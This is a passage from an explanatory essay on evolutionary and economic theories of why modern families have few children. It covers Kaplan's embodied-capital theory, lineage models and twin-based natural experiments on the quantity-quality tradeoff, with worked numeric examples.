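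Becker and Lewis's feedback appears here too. When parents already invest 20 units in each child, investing one more in each reduces the number they can raise by only about a twentieth. Anything that increases the resources needed for a child's survival, or the return on investing in it, therefore also favours more training.

Kaplan and colleagues use this to explain what happens when child mortality falls. Suppose parents have 48 units to spend on children, and they spend 10 on a child who grows up and 2 on one who dies in infancy. If half of all children die, parents spend an average of 6 units per birth, so they can have eight children, four of whom grow up. If no children die, they spend 10 on each and can have only 4.8. Births have dropped by 40 per cent, but the number of grown children has risen from four to 4.8. That number falls only if parents also spend more on each child, as the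 feedback encourages them to. If they spend 16 units on each, they have three.

### Why wage economies upset the system

At some point, further training no longer benefits a forager. In Kaplan's theory, the returns to schooling in a modern wage economy do not diminish until very high levels, so parents have no obvious point at which to stop investing in it. American pay fits this description. In 1958, men with graduate education earned about 2.3 times as much as men with only an elementary education. By 1990 they earned more than 3.5 times as much, and the gaps between men with some college, a bachelor's degree and a graduate degree had also widened.

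Suppose parents have 24 units to spend, and it takes 4 to keep a child alive. An untrained child grows up to earn 1, and each unit of training raises adult income by 30 per cent. The gains stop after two units in one economy and after eight in another.

| Training for each child | Children | Children's combined income if gains stop at 2 units | Children's combined income if gains continue to 8 units |
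|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.4 | 16.3 |

Parents who maximize their children's combined income have four children in the economy where gains from training stop early and two in the other. If income is food, and more food means more babies, each choice also yields the most grandchildren. But if income is money, and people have two children each whatever they earn, the income-maximizing parents in the second economy have the fewest grandchildren. Their two highly trained children give them four, while parents with six untrained children have twelve.

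Kaplan and colleagues think this is roughly what has happened. Nearly all of a forager's wealth is energy in people's bodies, and extra energy there makes conception more likely. Land, cattle and money, which they call *extra-somatic* wealth (wealth outside the body), do not trigger ovulation. They suggest that people who evolved to secure future wealth may now go on accumulating it at the expense of children, and use contraception to prevent pregnancies their bodies would otherwise produce.

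The theory also offers an explanation for the pattern that troubled Vining. When fertility began to fall, wealthier parents lost fewer children and were better educated, so they gained more from each year of a child's schooling and had reason to have smaller families first. Public health and public schools later gave poorer families similar incentives. Kaplan and colleagues expected rich and poor families to end up the same size, with the rich spending more on each child.

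None of this explains why families should shrink below two children, which Kaplan and colleagues attribute to delayed childbearing. People who plan to invest heavily in children first invest in themselves, spending their twenties studying and training. They also take longer to choose a partner, because a divorce would threaten the investment. Some then find they are too old to have the second child they wanted. Contraception now prevents most of the accidental births that used to make up for such shortfalls.

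### Tests in the United States

Kaplan and colleagues compared this account with two sets of interviews. The National Survey of Families and Households covered a random sample of 13,007 American men and women. For their own study in Albuquerque, New Mexico, they conducted 7,107 short interviews with men between 1990 and 1993, and 1,325 longer ones.

In the national survey, the link between education and delay had grown much stronger. Among women born after 1942, those with graduate or professional degrees married six years later than those who had not finished high school, and waited 4.5 years longer between marriage and their first child. For men the two gaps were 4.7 and 3.6 years. Women aged 35 to 44 averaged 2.77 children if they had dropped out of high school, 2.22 if they had a high school diploma, 1.95 if they had a bachelor's degree and 1.43 if they had a graduate degree. Some of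 the most educated women would have had children after the interview, but probably not enough to close the gap.

Women who married late had smaller families, as the theory requires. Only 5 per cent of women who married or moved in with a partner before age 25 stayed childless, compared with 88 per cent of those who did so after 40.

Kaplan and colleagues used the Albuquerque interviews to follow couples year by year. Among wives of the same age, each additional year of schooling lowered the odds of a first birth in a given year by about 5 per cent. Among couples with two children, the wife's schooling had no such effect on the odds of a third birth, but her age did. The odds that such a couple would have a third child in a given year were also 70 per cent lower after the baby boom than during it.

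Better-educated parents also tended to invest more in their children. Among 1,947 grown children of the Albuquerque men, those with richer or better-educated parents were more likely to have gone to college. Fathers with more children were less likely to help a child pay for college, and gave less when they did. But the number of full siblings made no detectable difference to whether a child went. The tradeoff therefore looks weaker in children's schooling than in fathers' spending.

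Kaplan and colleagues do not regard these tests as definitive. They had run some of the analyses before they formed the hypotheses, and they had no direct evidence that educated people delay children because they are choosier about partners. The link between schooling and late births may also arise partly because having children early limits schooling. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder cite a year-by-year analysis in which having children held back women's education more than education held back having children.

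### Populations entering markets

Societies that are only now moving from subsistence to wages allow a more direct look at the theory. Kaplan, Hooper and colleagues, in *The Causal Relationship between Fertility and Infant Mortality*, studied the Tsimane, forager-farmers in lowland Bolivia, between 2002 and 2010. At the birth rates of those years, a Tsimane woman would have 8.8 children on average. The results fit the theory's account of physiology well. After a baby died, mothers had their next birth at nearly three times the usual rate, presumably because they had stopped breastfeeding. Women who were not very thin had their next birth at a rate about 40 per cent higher than very thin women. In remote villages, a gap of less than two years between births raised the odds of the later baby's death about fourfold. Near towns and missions, where families could get medical care, short gaps did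 no measurable harm.

Tsimane infant mortality has fallen to about the same level as in the rest of Bolivia, but fertility has hardly changed. The Bolivian average dropped from 6.6 children per woman to 3.5 between 1975 and 2009. Kaplan and his co-authors think that smaller families bring little advantage as long as the returns to schooling are so low in isolated villages. The theory predicts this, but the study did not measure those returns. Mothers who spoke fluent Spanish, roughly one in ten, did have their next child at a markedly slower rate. Girls with at least four years of school had their first child later, though pregnancy may have ended some girls' schooling.

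The Shuar of Amazonian Ecuador are somewhat further along. Madimenos, Liebert and colleagues (2026), in *Market Integration and Reproductive Transitions Among Indigenous Shuar and Neighboring Nonindigenous Ecuadorians*, interviewed 360 Shuar women and 205 of their non-indigenous neighbours between 2008 and 2014. Shuar women past menopause had 8.1 births on average, compared with 5.9 for their neighbours. But Shuar women whose houses had features such as electricity, piped water and concrete had fewer births than other Shuar women. They had also begun to menstruate earlier, which suggests they grew up with more energy to spare. If so, better conditions made them physically readier to have children, yet they had fewer. Kaplan would expect this once wealth no longer raises fertility through its effects on the body.

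The Shuar evidence is thin, though. Only 40 of the Shuar women had finished having children, and the researchers recorded the state of their houses after the births, so having fewer children may have let families afford better houses. They also did not measure investment in children. *Women's subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* lists several other ways markets can lower fertility, including later marriage, access to contraception and the loss of relatives who encourage births. Elsewhere, contact with markets has raised fertility at first. Among the Pumé of Venezuela, for example, early contact brought more births and fewer infant deaths.

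### A theory of mismatch

Kaplan and colleagues argue that modern fertility reflects a mismatch, in which an old response to the returns on investment now lowers fitness. They write in 2002 that it is clear that "current fertility behavior does not maximize fitness", citing their earlier count of children and grandchildren in Albuquerque.

Kaplan's theory describes evolved parents who limit their families for the sake of their children's quality. It is easy to conclude from this that small families raise fitness, and other writers have blurred the two ideas. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, for example, explains falling fertility in industrialized countries by parents who "strive to maximize their children's long-term reproductive success". Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder cite a 2016 paper by Mary Shenk, Kaplan and Paul Hooper among works arguing that modern fertility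 decline may be adaptive. In the same discussion, they also cite it for the view that parents overestimate the cost of children and limit births too far.

The two meanings of *quality* add to the confusion. Kaplan's evidence from the United States concerns quality in the economists' sense. Among foragers the two senses largely coincided, since a skilled hunter could feed more children. Researchers would have to show that the two senses still coincide to show that small families are adaptive today, and Kaplan's theory explains why they no longer do.

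### Has the tradeoff been overemphasized?

Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder agree that parents in modern societies limit births to give each child more, and that this does not maximize fitness. But they think the tradeoff between number and quality explains rather little about why some people in traditional societies had more children than others. Lack studied a single clutch, whose chicks all need food at once, and the parents in Becker's model choose their whole family in one decision. People have children one at a time over twenty years or more, and their circumstances can change between births.

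Parents in traditional societies also do not raise their children alone. Grandparents and other relatives help, often when the need is greatest. Children in farming and foraging families produce food from an early age and look after younger siblings. In terms of Smith and Fretwell's model, the budget E grows with the number of children, so an extra child takes less from the others than it would if E were fixed. Adult siblings can also share food, mind each other's children and support each other in disputes.

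Parents cannot control many of the dangers to their children, such as drought, epidemics and war, which kill well-nourished children too. Once parents have given a child the basic care it needs, further investment may do little to keep it alive. If survival in the worked example stopped rising at an investment of 1.5 units, a parent would do best with eight offspring instead of 5.6. Modern medicine and sanitation remove many of these dangers, so the remaining differences in parental care matter more.

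Inherited property is the hardest case for this argument, because brothers who divide a farm or a herd each get less. But Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder find that parents usually solved this problem without having fewer children. They left the land to the eldest or the youngest son, or some of their children never married. Having extra children was safer because nobody could know which ones would survive or make good heirs.

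The tradeoff is hard to measure. Wealth can hide it in people, as good condition does in birds. But parents who lose a child often have another to replace it, so child deaths can lead to large families as well as result from them, and ignoring this exaggerates the tradeoff. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder judge from the field studies that high fertility often endangers children, but rarely so much that parents would have had more surviving children by having fewer births.

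They disagree with only part of Kaplan's theory. They accept that the tradeoff shaped human physiology, including single births, long pregnancies and the suppression of ovulation by breastfeeding. The Tsimane data support this part of the theory best. But they question whether people in the past also chose to have fewer children to improve each child's prospects. If people did not, a couple today who stop at two for their children's sake are not applying an ancestral strategy to modern conditions.

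Kaplan's theory can accommodate some of this, because in his account the consciously planned family is also new and only the sensitivity to returns is old. But he then needs to show how a disposition to train children well became a preference for having few of them, and neither the American surveys nor the field studies show this.

Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder suggest looking at other tradeoffs too. People may delay having children to improve their own position, or because in a large city a better partner always seems to be available. These explanations also cover people who never have children. Concern for the quality of each child can explain why a couple stop at two, but it can't explain childlessness, because a childless person leaves no descendants whose success could make up for the lost births.

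## The lineage account: fewer children now, more descendants later

Counting the offspring that survive to breed can mislead when family size affects how many grandchildren a family produces. Researchers then have to count descendants in later generations, as Kaplan and Lancaster note in the National Research Council's *Offspring* (2003). Several biologists and anthropologists have modeled this. In most of their models, parents pass on something besides genes, such as money, livestock or rank, and each child gets less of it in a larger family. The lineage claim holds in a model if the advantages children gain from a smaller family eventually produce more descendants than their parents gave up by having fewer children.

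### Heritable wealth

The anthropologist Alan Rogers published an early model of this kind in 1990, in *Evolutionary Economics of Human Reproduction*. In his model, children inherit wealth as well as genes, and selection favours the family size that leaves the most descendants in the distant future. In the same year, Henry Harpending and Rogers applied similar reasoning to societies divided into classes. As Colleran explains in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016), parents who spread their resources over many children make those children more likely to fall in the social order. If people at the bottom rarely manage to reproduce, a smaller family may leave more descendants.

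An example with invented numbers shows how much a line's size depends on its poor descendants. For simplicity, each person has one parent instead of two, so one child per person keeps the population steady. In one line, every rich person has three children, of whom one stays rich and two become poor. In the other, every rich person has two children, of whom on average 1.2 stay rich and 0.8 become poor. The descendants of the poor stay poor. The table shows how many living descendants one rich founder has in later generations.

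| Generation | Large families, poor leave 0.8 children | Small families, poor leave 0.8 children | Large families, poor leave 1.5 children | Small families, poor leave 1.5 children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 10.5 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 42.6 | 25.4 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 18.4 | 228 | 143 |

When each poor person leaves 0.8 children, the poor branches of both lines shrink, and long-run growth depends only on the rich members. Each rich person in the large-family line has one rich child, so that line stops growing. The small-family line eventually grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation. It catches up with the large-family line in the sixth generation and has nearly twice as many members by the tenth.

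When each poor person leaves 1.5 children, the poor branches grow faster than the rich ones. Both lines eventually grow by a factor of 1.5 each generation, and the large-family line stays about 1.5 times bigger because it started with more poor children.

A rich parent who has the smaller family gives up 1.2 poor children for an extra 0.2 of a rich one. This produces more distant descendants only if a rich child leads to more than six times as many as a poor child, which in this example requires each poor person to have fewer than about 1.33 children. For the small-family line to keep pulling ahead, each poor person must have fewer than 1.2. No line can grow by a fifth every generation forever, and in a population of steady size the claim holds only if the poor are dying out.

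The small-family advantage also depends on poor descendants staying poor. Suppose the poor still leave 0.8 children each, but one in eight of those children becomes rich. The two lines then grow at almost the same rate, by a factor of 1.33 per generation for small families and 1.32 for large ones. If one in four becomes rich, the large-family line grows faster, at 1.46 against 1.40, because more descendants of the children who became poor are rich again.

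The example also answers part of Lam's objection that a lineage could gain from small families only if some later generation had very large ones. The small-family line in the left half of the table never has a large family, and it gains because the other line's poor members die out.

Rogers concluded that limiting the number of children is best in poor environments, while having as many as possible is best in rich ones. This makes it harder for the lineage account to explain small families in affluent societies, where child deaths are rare and poor people can raise large families. In the American survey that Kaplan and colleagues used, the least educated women had the most children. A defender could reply that rich countries still count as poor environments because good jobs and houses are scarce, but that scarcity would have to reduce how many children people have, not just what they earn.

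### What a rich child is worth

The biologist Alan Grafen (1998), in *Fertility and Labour Supply in Femina economica*, worked out how selection would weigh children with different prospects. He imagined a species of women who reproduce without men. Each woman divides her time between working for wages and raising daughters, and decides what kind of work each daughter will do. Wages depend on how many women do each kind of work. Grafen proved that natural selection would lead every woman to act as if she were maximizing

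v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …

where h₁ is the number of daughters she has of type 1, and v₁ is the *reproductive value* of that type, meaning how much one such daughter contributes to the gene pool of distant generations. In the two-class example, if poor people leave 1.5 children each and rich people have large families, a rich child has four times the reproductive value of a poor one. That is a large difference, but the small family needs a ratio of more than six.

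Grafen offered his result as a possible answer to Vining. Women who maximize this sum may have fewer daughters so that each has better prospects. Or rich and poor women may have the same number of daughters, even though a rich daughter has a higher reproductive value. A weak link between wealth and number of children therefore doesn't rule out a strong link between wealth and long-run fitness. But Grafen thought it quite unclear whether reproductive values differ enough to answer Vining.

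His result does not extend to a society of two classes in which the rich have fewer surviving children than the poor. At equilibrium, the combined reproductive value of a parent's children equals the parent's own reproductive value multiplied by g, the population's growth factor per generation. Suppose that rich people have a higher reproductive value than poor people. Each child of a rich parent then has at most the parent's reproductive value, so the parent needs at least g children to reach the required total. Each child of a poor parent has at least the parent's reproductive value, so the parent can have at most g children. The rich must therefore have at least as many children as the poor.

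If the rich have fewer children in every generation, as in most of the cohorts Vining reviewed, wealth cannot be raising a child's reproductive value, so parents gain no fitness by having fewer children to keep them rich. This conclusion assumes the pattern lasts, and it could fail if rare disasters kill mostly the poor. With more than two classes, the argument applies only to the classes with the highest and lowest reproductive value, so fertility could still fall with wealth among the classes in between.

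Grafen also sketched how his theory might apply to England, where births began to fall steeply around 1870. Demand for completely unskilled workers was shrinking, and people generally needed a secure income before they could marry. Parents who saw that unskilled children might never marry would have had a Darwinian reason to raise fewer children and train them. Births fell fastest among groups who could educate their children, and stayed high among miners, whose towns still needed unskilled and child labour. Grafen called the account tentative and suggested tests, such as whether the surplus of unskilled workers appeared before births fell, and whether the trained children had enough children themselves to make up for their smaller number.

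Bobbi Low's *A Biologist's Perspective on Human Evolutionary Demography* (2024) describes a similar case in Thailand. Young people there needed a secure job before they could start a family, and getting one required a secondary education that their parents had to pay for. Couples discussed how much schooling they could afford, and within roughly a decade family size fell from 8–10 children to about two. For those parents to have gained fitness, two children with secondary schooling would need to have at least as many children in total as eight without it.

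### Herders who must endow their sons

In societies where a man needs livestock to marry, wealth affects reproduction. The anthropologist Ruth Mace modelled this in the 1990s, drawing on the Gabbra, camel herders in northern Kenya. Parents in her model pass on animals, and the best family size is the one that leaves the most descendants, given that sons' chances of marrying depend on the animals they inherit.

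Suppose a father can spare 30 camels over his lifetime, and each son costs two camels to raise and eight more to marry off. With three sons, he spends six camels on raising them and 24 on their marriages, so all three marry. With five sons, he spends ten on raising them and has 20 left, enough for only two marriages. He therefore has more grandchildren with three sons than with five. Colleran reports that in Mace's early models, higher costs of marriage and child-rearing could in principle reduce the best number of children to very low levels.

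Low describes parents acting on such prospects among the Mukogodo, the poorest people in their region of Kenya. Mukogodo men can rarely pay what a bride's family demands, but the women can marry into richer neighbouring groups. Parents feed their daughters more than their sons and take the daughters to the clinic more often.

These cases do not apply easily to a couple like Lena and Jonas. A son in Hamburg does not need an inheritance to have a child, and many people there have children without owning property. Colleran groups Mace's hypothesis with those in which low fertility is no longer adaptive. On this hypothesis, parents once gained descendants by building up wealth for their heirs, but market economies let them keep accumulating it without limit. In *When not to have another baby*, Mace includes low fertility after the demographic transition among the phenomena that appear to challenge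 evolutionary approaches.

### Insurance against bad luck

Bruce Winterhalder and Paul Leslie proposed in 2002 that parents have extra children when deaths are hard to predict, and can stop earlier when deaths are predictable. In their model, parents maximize fitness averaged over good and bad luck. The model does not require children to inherit wealth.

Suppose parents want at least a 95 per cent chance that two children will grow up. If each child has a 30 per cent risk of dying, they need five births. If the risk is 1 per cent, they need only two. The average number of survivors also falls, from 3.5 to about two, so this argument can explain why families ended up with fewer living children as well as fewer births. But it assumes that a couple gains little from a third surviving child and loses a great deal by having only one. If every surviving child added equally to fitness, the couple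 would do best to keep having children whatever the risk.

A line that is less likely to die out need not leave more descendants, though people sometimes defend small, well-endowed families on the ground that they make a line safer. If everyone in a line has exactly one child, again counting one parent per person, the line never dies out but never grows. If each person instead has a 60 per cent chance of having three children and a 40 per cent chance of having none, the line has a 46 per cent chance of eventually dying out, but the average founder has 19 living descendants after five generations. If many people in a large population inherit this riskier habit, it will spread, even though nearly half of their lines will disappear.

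This averaging works because some families are lucky while others are not, but a famine or an epidemic can strike everyone with the same habit at once. James Boone and Karen Kessler built their lineage model on this point in *More Status or More Children?* (1999). Parents who have fewer children can pass on higher status, and high-status families get first access to food and safety in a crisis. Having fewer children leaves them with fewer descendants in ordinary times, but more of their descendants survive crises. The best strategy leaves the most descendants over a long period that includes some crises.

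Suppose that high-status lines stay the same size in ordinary generations and low-status lines grow by 20 per cent. In a crisis, 90 per cent of high-status people and 30 per cent of low-status people survive. The low-status lines then need about six ordinary generations to regain their earlier share of the population. If crises come more often than that, the high-status lines' share rises over time. If a crisis comes after every ten ordinary generations, the low-status lines nearly double in size over each cycle, while the high-status lines shrink by a tenth.

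Whether having fewer children leads to more descendants therefore depends on how often crises come and how well status protects people. In Sergey Orlov's later model of the same question, the choice between status and children depends on the wage gap as long as crises are absent or mild. Under some conditions, families then do best to have few children and educate them as far as possible. When crises are severe enough, investing in status is best whatever the wage gap.

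This version of the lineage claim is the hardest to test in rich countries, because several generations of ordinary life provide little evidence about it. Low fertility could leave fewer descendants now and still leave more after some future catastrophe. But the catastrophe would have to kill far more poor people than rich ones, and the advantages that small families pass on today would have to be what protected their descendants. Those advantages include university degrees, which would less obviously save a household in a famine than a full granary would.

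### Escalating competition

The models so far do not easily explain why richer people often have fewer children. Hill and Reeve (2005), in *Low fertility in humans as the evolutionary outcome of snowballing resource games*, report that earlier attempts to derive this pattern from natural selection all predicted the opposite. They used game theory, in which the best choice depends on what others choose, to find how families should divide their effort between raising offspring and gaining resources. Their model assumes that descendants inherit the resources and that long-term accumulation strongly affects whether a family line survives. It predicts lower fertility when more resources are available and when working harder for them would greatly improve the line's chances of survival.

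A simpler contest, made up for illustration, shows how such competition reduces fertility. Let a family put a share e of its effort into gaining resources and the rest into having children, while other families put in an average share E. Its number of lasting descendants is proportional to

(1 − e) × (e / E)^a

where a measures how strongly a line's survival depends on having more than its rivals. The best choice works out at

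e = a / (1 + a)

If *a* is 0.5, families put a third of their effort into resources and two thirds into children. If *a* rises to 2, they put two thirds into resources and have half as many children. No family gains an advantage, because all have made the same change, but a family that went back to the old division would leave half as many descendants as its neighbours.

Parents in Kim and colleagues' economic model of South Korea also compete, but they do so because they care how their children compare with others, whereas families that fall behind in Hill and Reeve's model risk leaving no descendants. In *Status Competition, Inequality, and Fertility* (2016), Mary Shenk, Kaplan and Paul Hooper also model competition for rank. Parents in their model invest in a child's social status as well as its health, strength and skills, and the best investment depends on how unequal the society is.

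Hill and Reeve's model can produce the pattern that troubled Vining, which makes it the most promising form of the lineage claim for affluent societies. Its central assumption, that wealth helps keep a line going, is the one that most needs support in those societies. Almost all children in rich countries survive to adulthood, so extra wealth would have to preserve a line in some other way, perhaps by helping descendants find partners and have children. If lines with little wealth do not die out more often than others, *a* is close to zero, and families in the contest above should put nearly all their effort into children.

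### How selection could have changed direction

Small families may have had an advantage in the past that they have since lost. *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth* (Galor and Moav, 2002) presents a model in which this happens. People inherit a preference for either more children or better-educated ones, and pass it on unchanged. As in Becker's models, parents maximize their own satisfaction rather than the number of their descendants. Natural selection acts on the preferences because people with one preference have more children than people with the other.

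Let τ be the share of a parent's time that it takes to raise a child at all, and e the extra share that goes on the child's education. A parent who spends a share T of the available time on children has

n = T / (τ + e)

of them. For poor people, T depends on income. As in Hannusch and Yum's simplified growth model, subsistence, s, comes first, so if they could earn z by working all the time,

T = 1 − s/z

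When people are poor, education affects fertility in two ways. Each child takes more time to raise, but educated children earn more as adults and can spend more time on children of their own. Once people are well above subsistence, T stays the same however much they earn, so education only increases the time each child takes.

The table gives an illustrative calculation, again assuming each person has one parent. Galor and Moav call the two kinds of people the quantity type and the quality type, using *quality* in the economist's sense of education and skill.

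| | Quantity type | Quality type |
|---|---|---|
| **Before sustained growth** | | |
| Potential income, as a multiple of subsistence | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Share of time for children | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Time needed for each child | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Children | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| **After sustained growth begins** | | |
| Share of time for children | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Time needed for each child | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Children | 1.5 | 1.0 |

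The first quality-type parent in a poor population grew up without the extra education and earns no more than the others, so the same 0.10 of time is enough for only 0.67 children instead of one. Those children are better educated and have 1.33 children each. In the third generation the founder has 1.19 descendants, while a quantity-type neighbour has one. In Galor and Moav's model, then, having fewer children can leave more descendants within three generations. But the lineage gets ahead because the founder's descendants use their greater wealth to have more children than their neighbours, as well as better-educated ones.

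As quality types spread, they set off the feedback between education and technology in Galor and Weil's model, and even quantity types educate their children more. Once incomes have risen enough that subsistence no longer limits families, selection favours quantity types, who now have more children than quality types. Collins, Baer and Weber, in *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, argue that quality types are then at a disadvantage because they overinvest in their children's education. Galor and Moav's model supports the lineage claim for the period before industrialization and the mismatch claim for the period after it.

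The reversal may not be permanent either. In *Essays on Human Evolution and Economic Growth*, Jason Collins (2015) simulated Galor and Moav's model and reproduced the long stagnation and industrial take-off they describe. But if some people had a strong enough preference for many children, their descendants could become so numerous that average education fell and the economy returned to stagnation.

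Galor and Moav had some evidence that people inherit a tendency to have larger or smaller families. In comparisons of identical and fraternal twins in Denmark, genes accounted for slightly more than a quarter of the differences in completed fertility. These comparisons don't show that anyone inherits a preference for educating children, and Galor and Moav admit that their account of how such preferences gradually spread was hard to confirm with historical data.

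### When does the advantage turn into descendants?

Small families can win under some conditions, but those conditions may not be realistic. Low, Simon and Anderson (2002), in *An Evolutionary Ecological Perspective on Demographic Transitions*, took plausible values from earlier research and asked how much social and economic advantage would make up for starting a family later and having fewer children. According to Colleran, they found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which lineages that bred late and had few children persisted at the expense of those that bred early and had many.

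In a growing population, having children late further reduces the number of descendants a small family leaves. If two lines both grow by half in each generation, one with generations of 25 years and the other with generations of 30, the first will have multiplied by 11.4 after 150 years and the second by 7.6. In a shrinking population, late births help because the line goes through fewer generations of decline in the same period. This gives late parents in countries such as Germany a small advantage, but it doesn't make up for having fewer children than others.

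Colleran sorts evolutionary explanations of low fertility into twelve hypotheses, only three of which treat it as adaptive for individuals, families or lineages. The first is that selection favours long-run success or protection against extinction, and she places Boone and Kessler, Hill and Reeve, and Low and colleagues' 2002 model here. The second, found in the work of Rogers and Harpending, is that low fertility is a strategy for social mobility. The third is based on uncertainty about child deaths. She puts Kaplan's theory of embodied capital among the eight that do not treat low fertility as adaptive. In the remaining hypothesis, low fertility harms individuals but helps their society compete with others, for example by making it richer and more attractive to migrants.

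She challenges the lineage models by asking how many generations researchers should count, and why people would have switched from maximizing their number of children to maximizing more distant descendants. A model that sets no limit on the number of generations is hard to refute. In the two-class example, the small-family line is behind for five generations, well over a century, before it catches up. Someone who compared the two lines after three generations would wrongly conclude that small families leave fewer descendants in the long run.

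Colleran also asks why selection would favour a change in what people pursue, from children to wealth or status. Grafen's theory can explain this if people can judge how much wealth or status will help their children to reproduce. But he allowed that people might judge this wrongly, for example by overvaluing status, and so have fewer children than is best for their fitness.

Above all, she wants to know when low-fertility families start "cashing in" on their advantages by having more descendants. Collins and colleagues describe a 2002 model by Arthur Gandolfi and his co-authors that shows why this matters. In the model, people maximize the wealth of their line over the generations, and later members can spend it on children as needed. A line that keeps saving never gets the extra descendants. Collins and colleagues object that in developed countries people from larger families tend to have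 more children themselves, so the descendants of small families seem to keep saving while the others' lead in number of descendants grows.

Colleran concluded in 2016 that no evidence had yet justified the assumption that low-fertility families eventually have more descendants. She said they might still do so if resources become scarcer and more unequal. But researchers can test most of these models without waiting for that, by checking within two generations whether children from smaller families do better because their families were small, and whether those who do better have more children.

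## Do children from smaller families do better because the family is small?

The economic and lineage claims both depend on children benefiting from having fewer siblings, as does Kaplan's version of the mismatch claim, in which parents limit births for their children's sake. National figures are consistent with this but don't establish it. According to IZA World of Labor's *The quantity–quality fertility–education trade-off*, Niger had a fertility rate of 7.0 and a college enrolment rate of 3.7 per cent in 2017, while South Korea had a fertility rate of 1.0 and an enrolment rate of 94.3 per cent. But Niger is also far poorer and spends much less on schools. Families within one country also differ in more than size.

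### Why a raw comparison misleads

In the worked example of the economists' model, one couple has two children and spends €10,000 a year on each. Another couple, who care less about quality, has three and spends about €3,300 on each. If the first couple has an unplanned third child, childcare takes 30 per cent of their time, leaving €70,000. They divide this between their children and themselves according to the weights they place on each, 0.2 and 0.6, so each child gets about €5,800. The extra child therefore accounts for €4,200 of the €6,700 gap between the couples, and their different preferences account for the other €2,500. A researcher who compared the two couples in a survey would attribute the whole gap to family size.

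Where rich parents have more children, their wealth can hide the disadvantage of growing up in a large family. Where they have fewer, as in Norway, it can make the disadvantage look larger than it is.

Black, Devereux and Salvanes (2005), in *The More the Merrier*, used records of the whole Norwegian population aged 16 to 74 at some point between 1986 and 2000. Children averaged 0.18 fewer years of schooling for each additional child in the family. Adjusting for the parents' education and the father's age reduced this difference to 0.095 years, and also adjusting for birth order reduced it to 0.01.

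Birth order matters because large families contain more later-born children, who had less schooling than their older brothers and sisters. *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success* (Lawson, Makoli and Goodman, 2013) points out that parents can cause such differences without having favourites. Suppose parents have four hours a day for their children, always divide them equally, and have a second baby when the first child is three. Over each child's first six years, the older one gets an average of three hours a day and the younger one gets two.

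A third child can therefore lower a family's average schooling without reducing the schooling of the first two. Family size may still have an effect of its own. Urzúa and co-authors (2020) found in Danish records that children from smaller families did better than children of the same birth order from larger families.

### Twins and same-sex siblings as natural experiments

The ideal experiment would give some families an extra child at random. Rosenzweig and Wolpin (1980) used twin births as a substitute in *Testing the quantity-quality fertility model*. A couple who want two children and have twins at the second birth end up with three. In the later version of the method, researchers compare the couple's first child with the first children of couples whose second birth was a single baby. Both sets of parents had a second birth, so on average they should have wanted equally large families.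 Researchers leave out the twins because twins tend to weigh less at birth, and they leave out any children born after the twins because parents who continue after twins may be unusual.

Twins at the second birth add less than one child to the average family, because some couples who have a single second baby go on to have a third child. In Norway, they added 0.7 to 0.8. If firstborns with twin siblings had 0.07 fewer years of schooling and 0.7 more siblings, the estimated effect of each extra sibling would be 0.1 fewer years of schooling (0.07 / 0.7).

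Another natural experiment uses the sex of the first two children. Many parents want both a boy and a girl, so couples with two boys or two girls are more likely to try for a third child. In Norway, having two children of the same sex added only 0.086 children to the average family, so the method needs very large samples.

Both methods work only if chance decides which families have twins or same-sex children, and if the event affects the older children only by making the family larger. The second condition could fail in several ways. Norwegian children had less schooling when their next two siblings were close in age, so a twin birth may do more harm than an ordinary extra child. But parents may also shift money and attention from frailer twins to the older child, which would hide harm from the larger family. Two brothers can share a bedroom and clothes, which saves money. When Black and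 colleagues used the sex of the first two children, an extra sibling appeared to add 0.28 years of schooling. They did not believe this, and suspected that having a sibling of the same sex helps a child directly.

### Results from India, Norway and Israel

Rosenzweig and Wolpin found that larger families in India lowered child quality in the economists' sense. But their sample contained only 25 pairs of twins, and Black and colleagues call the estimate imprecise. The sample also included children born after the twins, so the estimate mixed the effect of family size with that of birth order.

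The Norwegian study had enough twins to estimate the effect much more precisely. In families with at least two births, an extra sibling raised the first child's schooling by an estimated 0.04 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.13, which rules out a loss of more than about 0.06 years. The estimates for the older children in families with at least three or at least four births were also close to zero, but losses of up to 0.10 and 0.14 years, respectively, remained possible.

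Angrist, Lavy and Schlosser (2010), in *Multiple Experiments for the Causal Link between the Quantity and Quality of Children*, linked the Israeli censuses of 1983 and 1995 to the population register. They studied Jewish Israelis, including those of North African and Middle Eastern origin, who were poorer than average and typically had large families. Firstborns had 0.145 fewer years of schooling for each additional sibling. But when they used twin births and the sex of the first two children to estimate the effect of an additional sibling, the estimate was +0.16 years, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.37. They found no clear effect on work or earnings either.

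They also tested whether parents favour the older child after a twin birth. Some mothers, such as those who started very young, tend to have large families whether or not they have twins, so a twin birth did not harm their older children by making the family larger. If parents had shifted resources away from the twins, these older children should have gained, but they did no better than other children.

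The average effect of an extra sibling can be near zero even if siblings help children in some families and harm them in others. *Rationed Fertility* (Guo, Yi and Zhang, 2016) describes work by Magne Mogstad and Matthew Wiswall, who allowed the effect to change with each additional child and found that an extra sibling helped children in small families and harmed those in large ones.

### Healthier mothers have more twins

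Healthier mothers are more likely to have twins, so twin births are not entirely random. In *Analysis of Twins*, Bhalotra and Clarke (2022) summarize their earlier study of almost 17 million births in 72 countries, which compared mothers on sixteen indicators, including height, smoking, diabetes and access to prenatal care. An improvement of one standard deviation in an indicator typically raised the chance of twins by 6 to 12 per cent. Twin pregnancies are more likely than single ones to end in miscarriage, especially if the mother is in poor health, so healthier women carry more of them to term.

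Healthier mothers are more likely to have twins, and their children tend to be better educated. The older siblings of twins therefore start with an advantage that can offset the disadvantage of a larger family, which biases twin studies towards finding no tradeoff.

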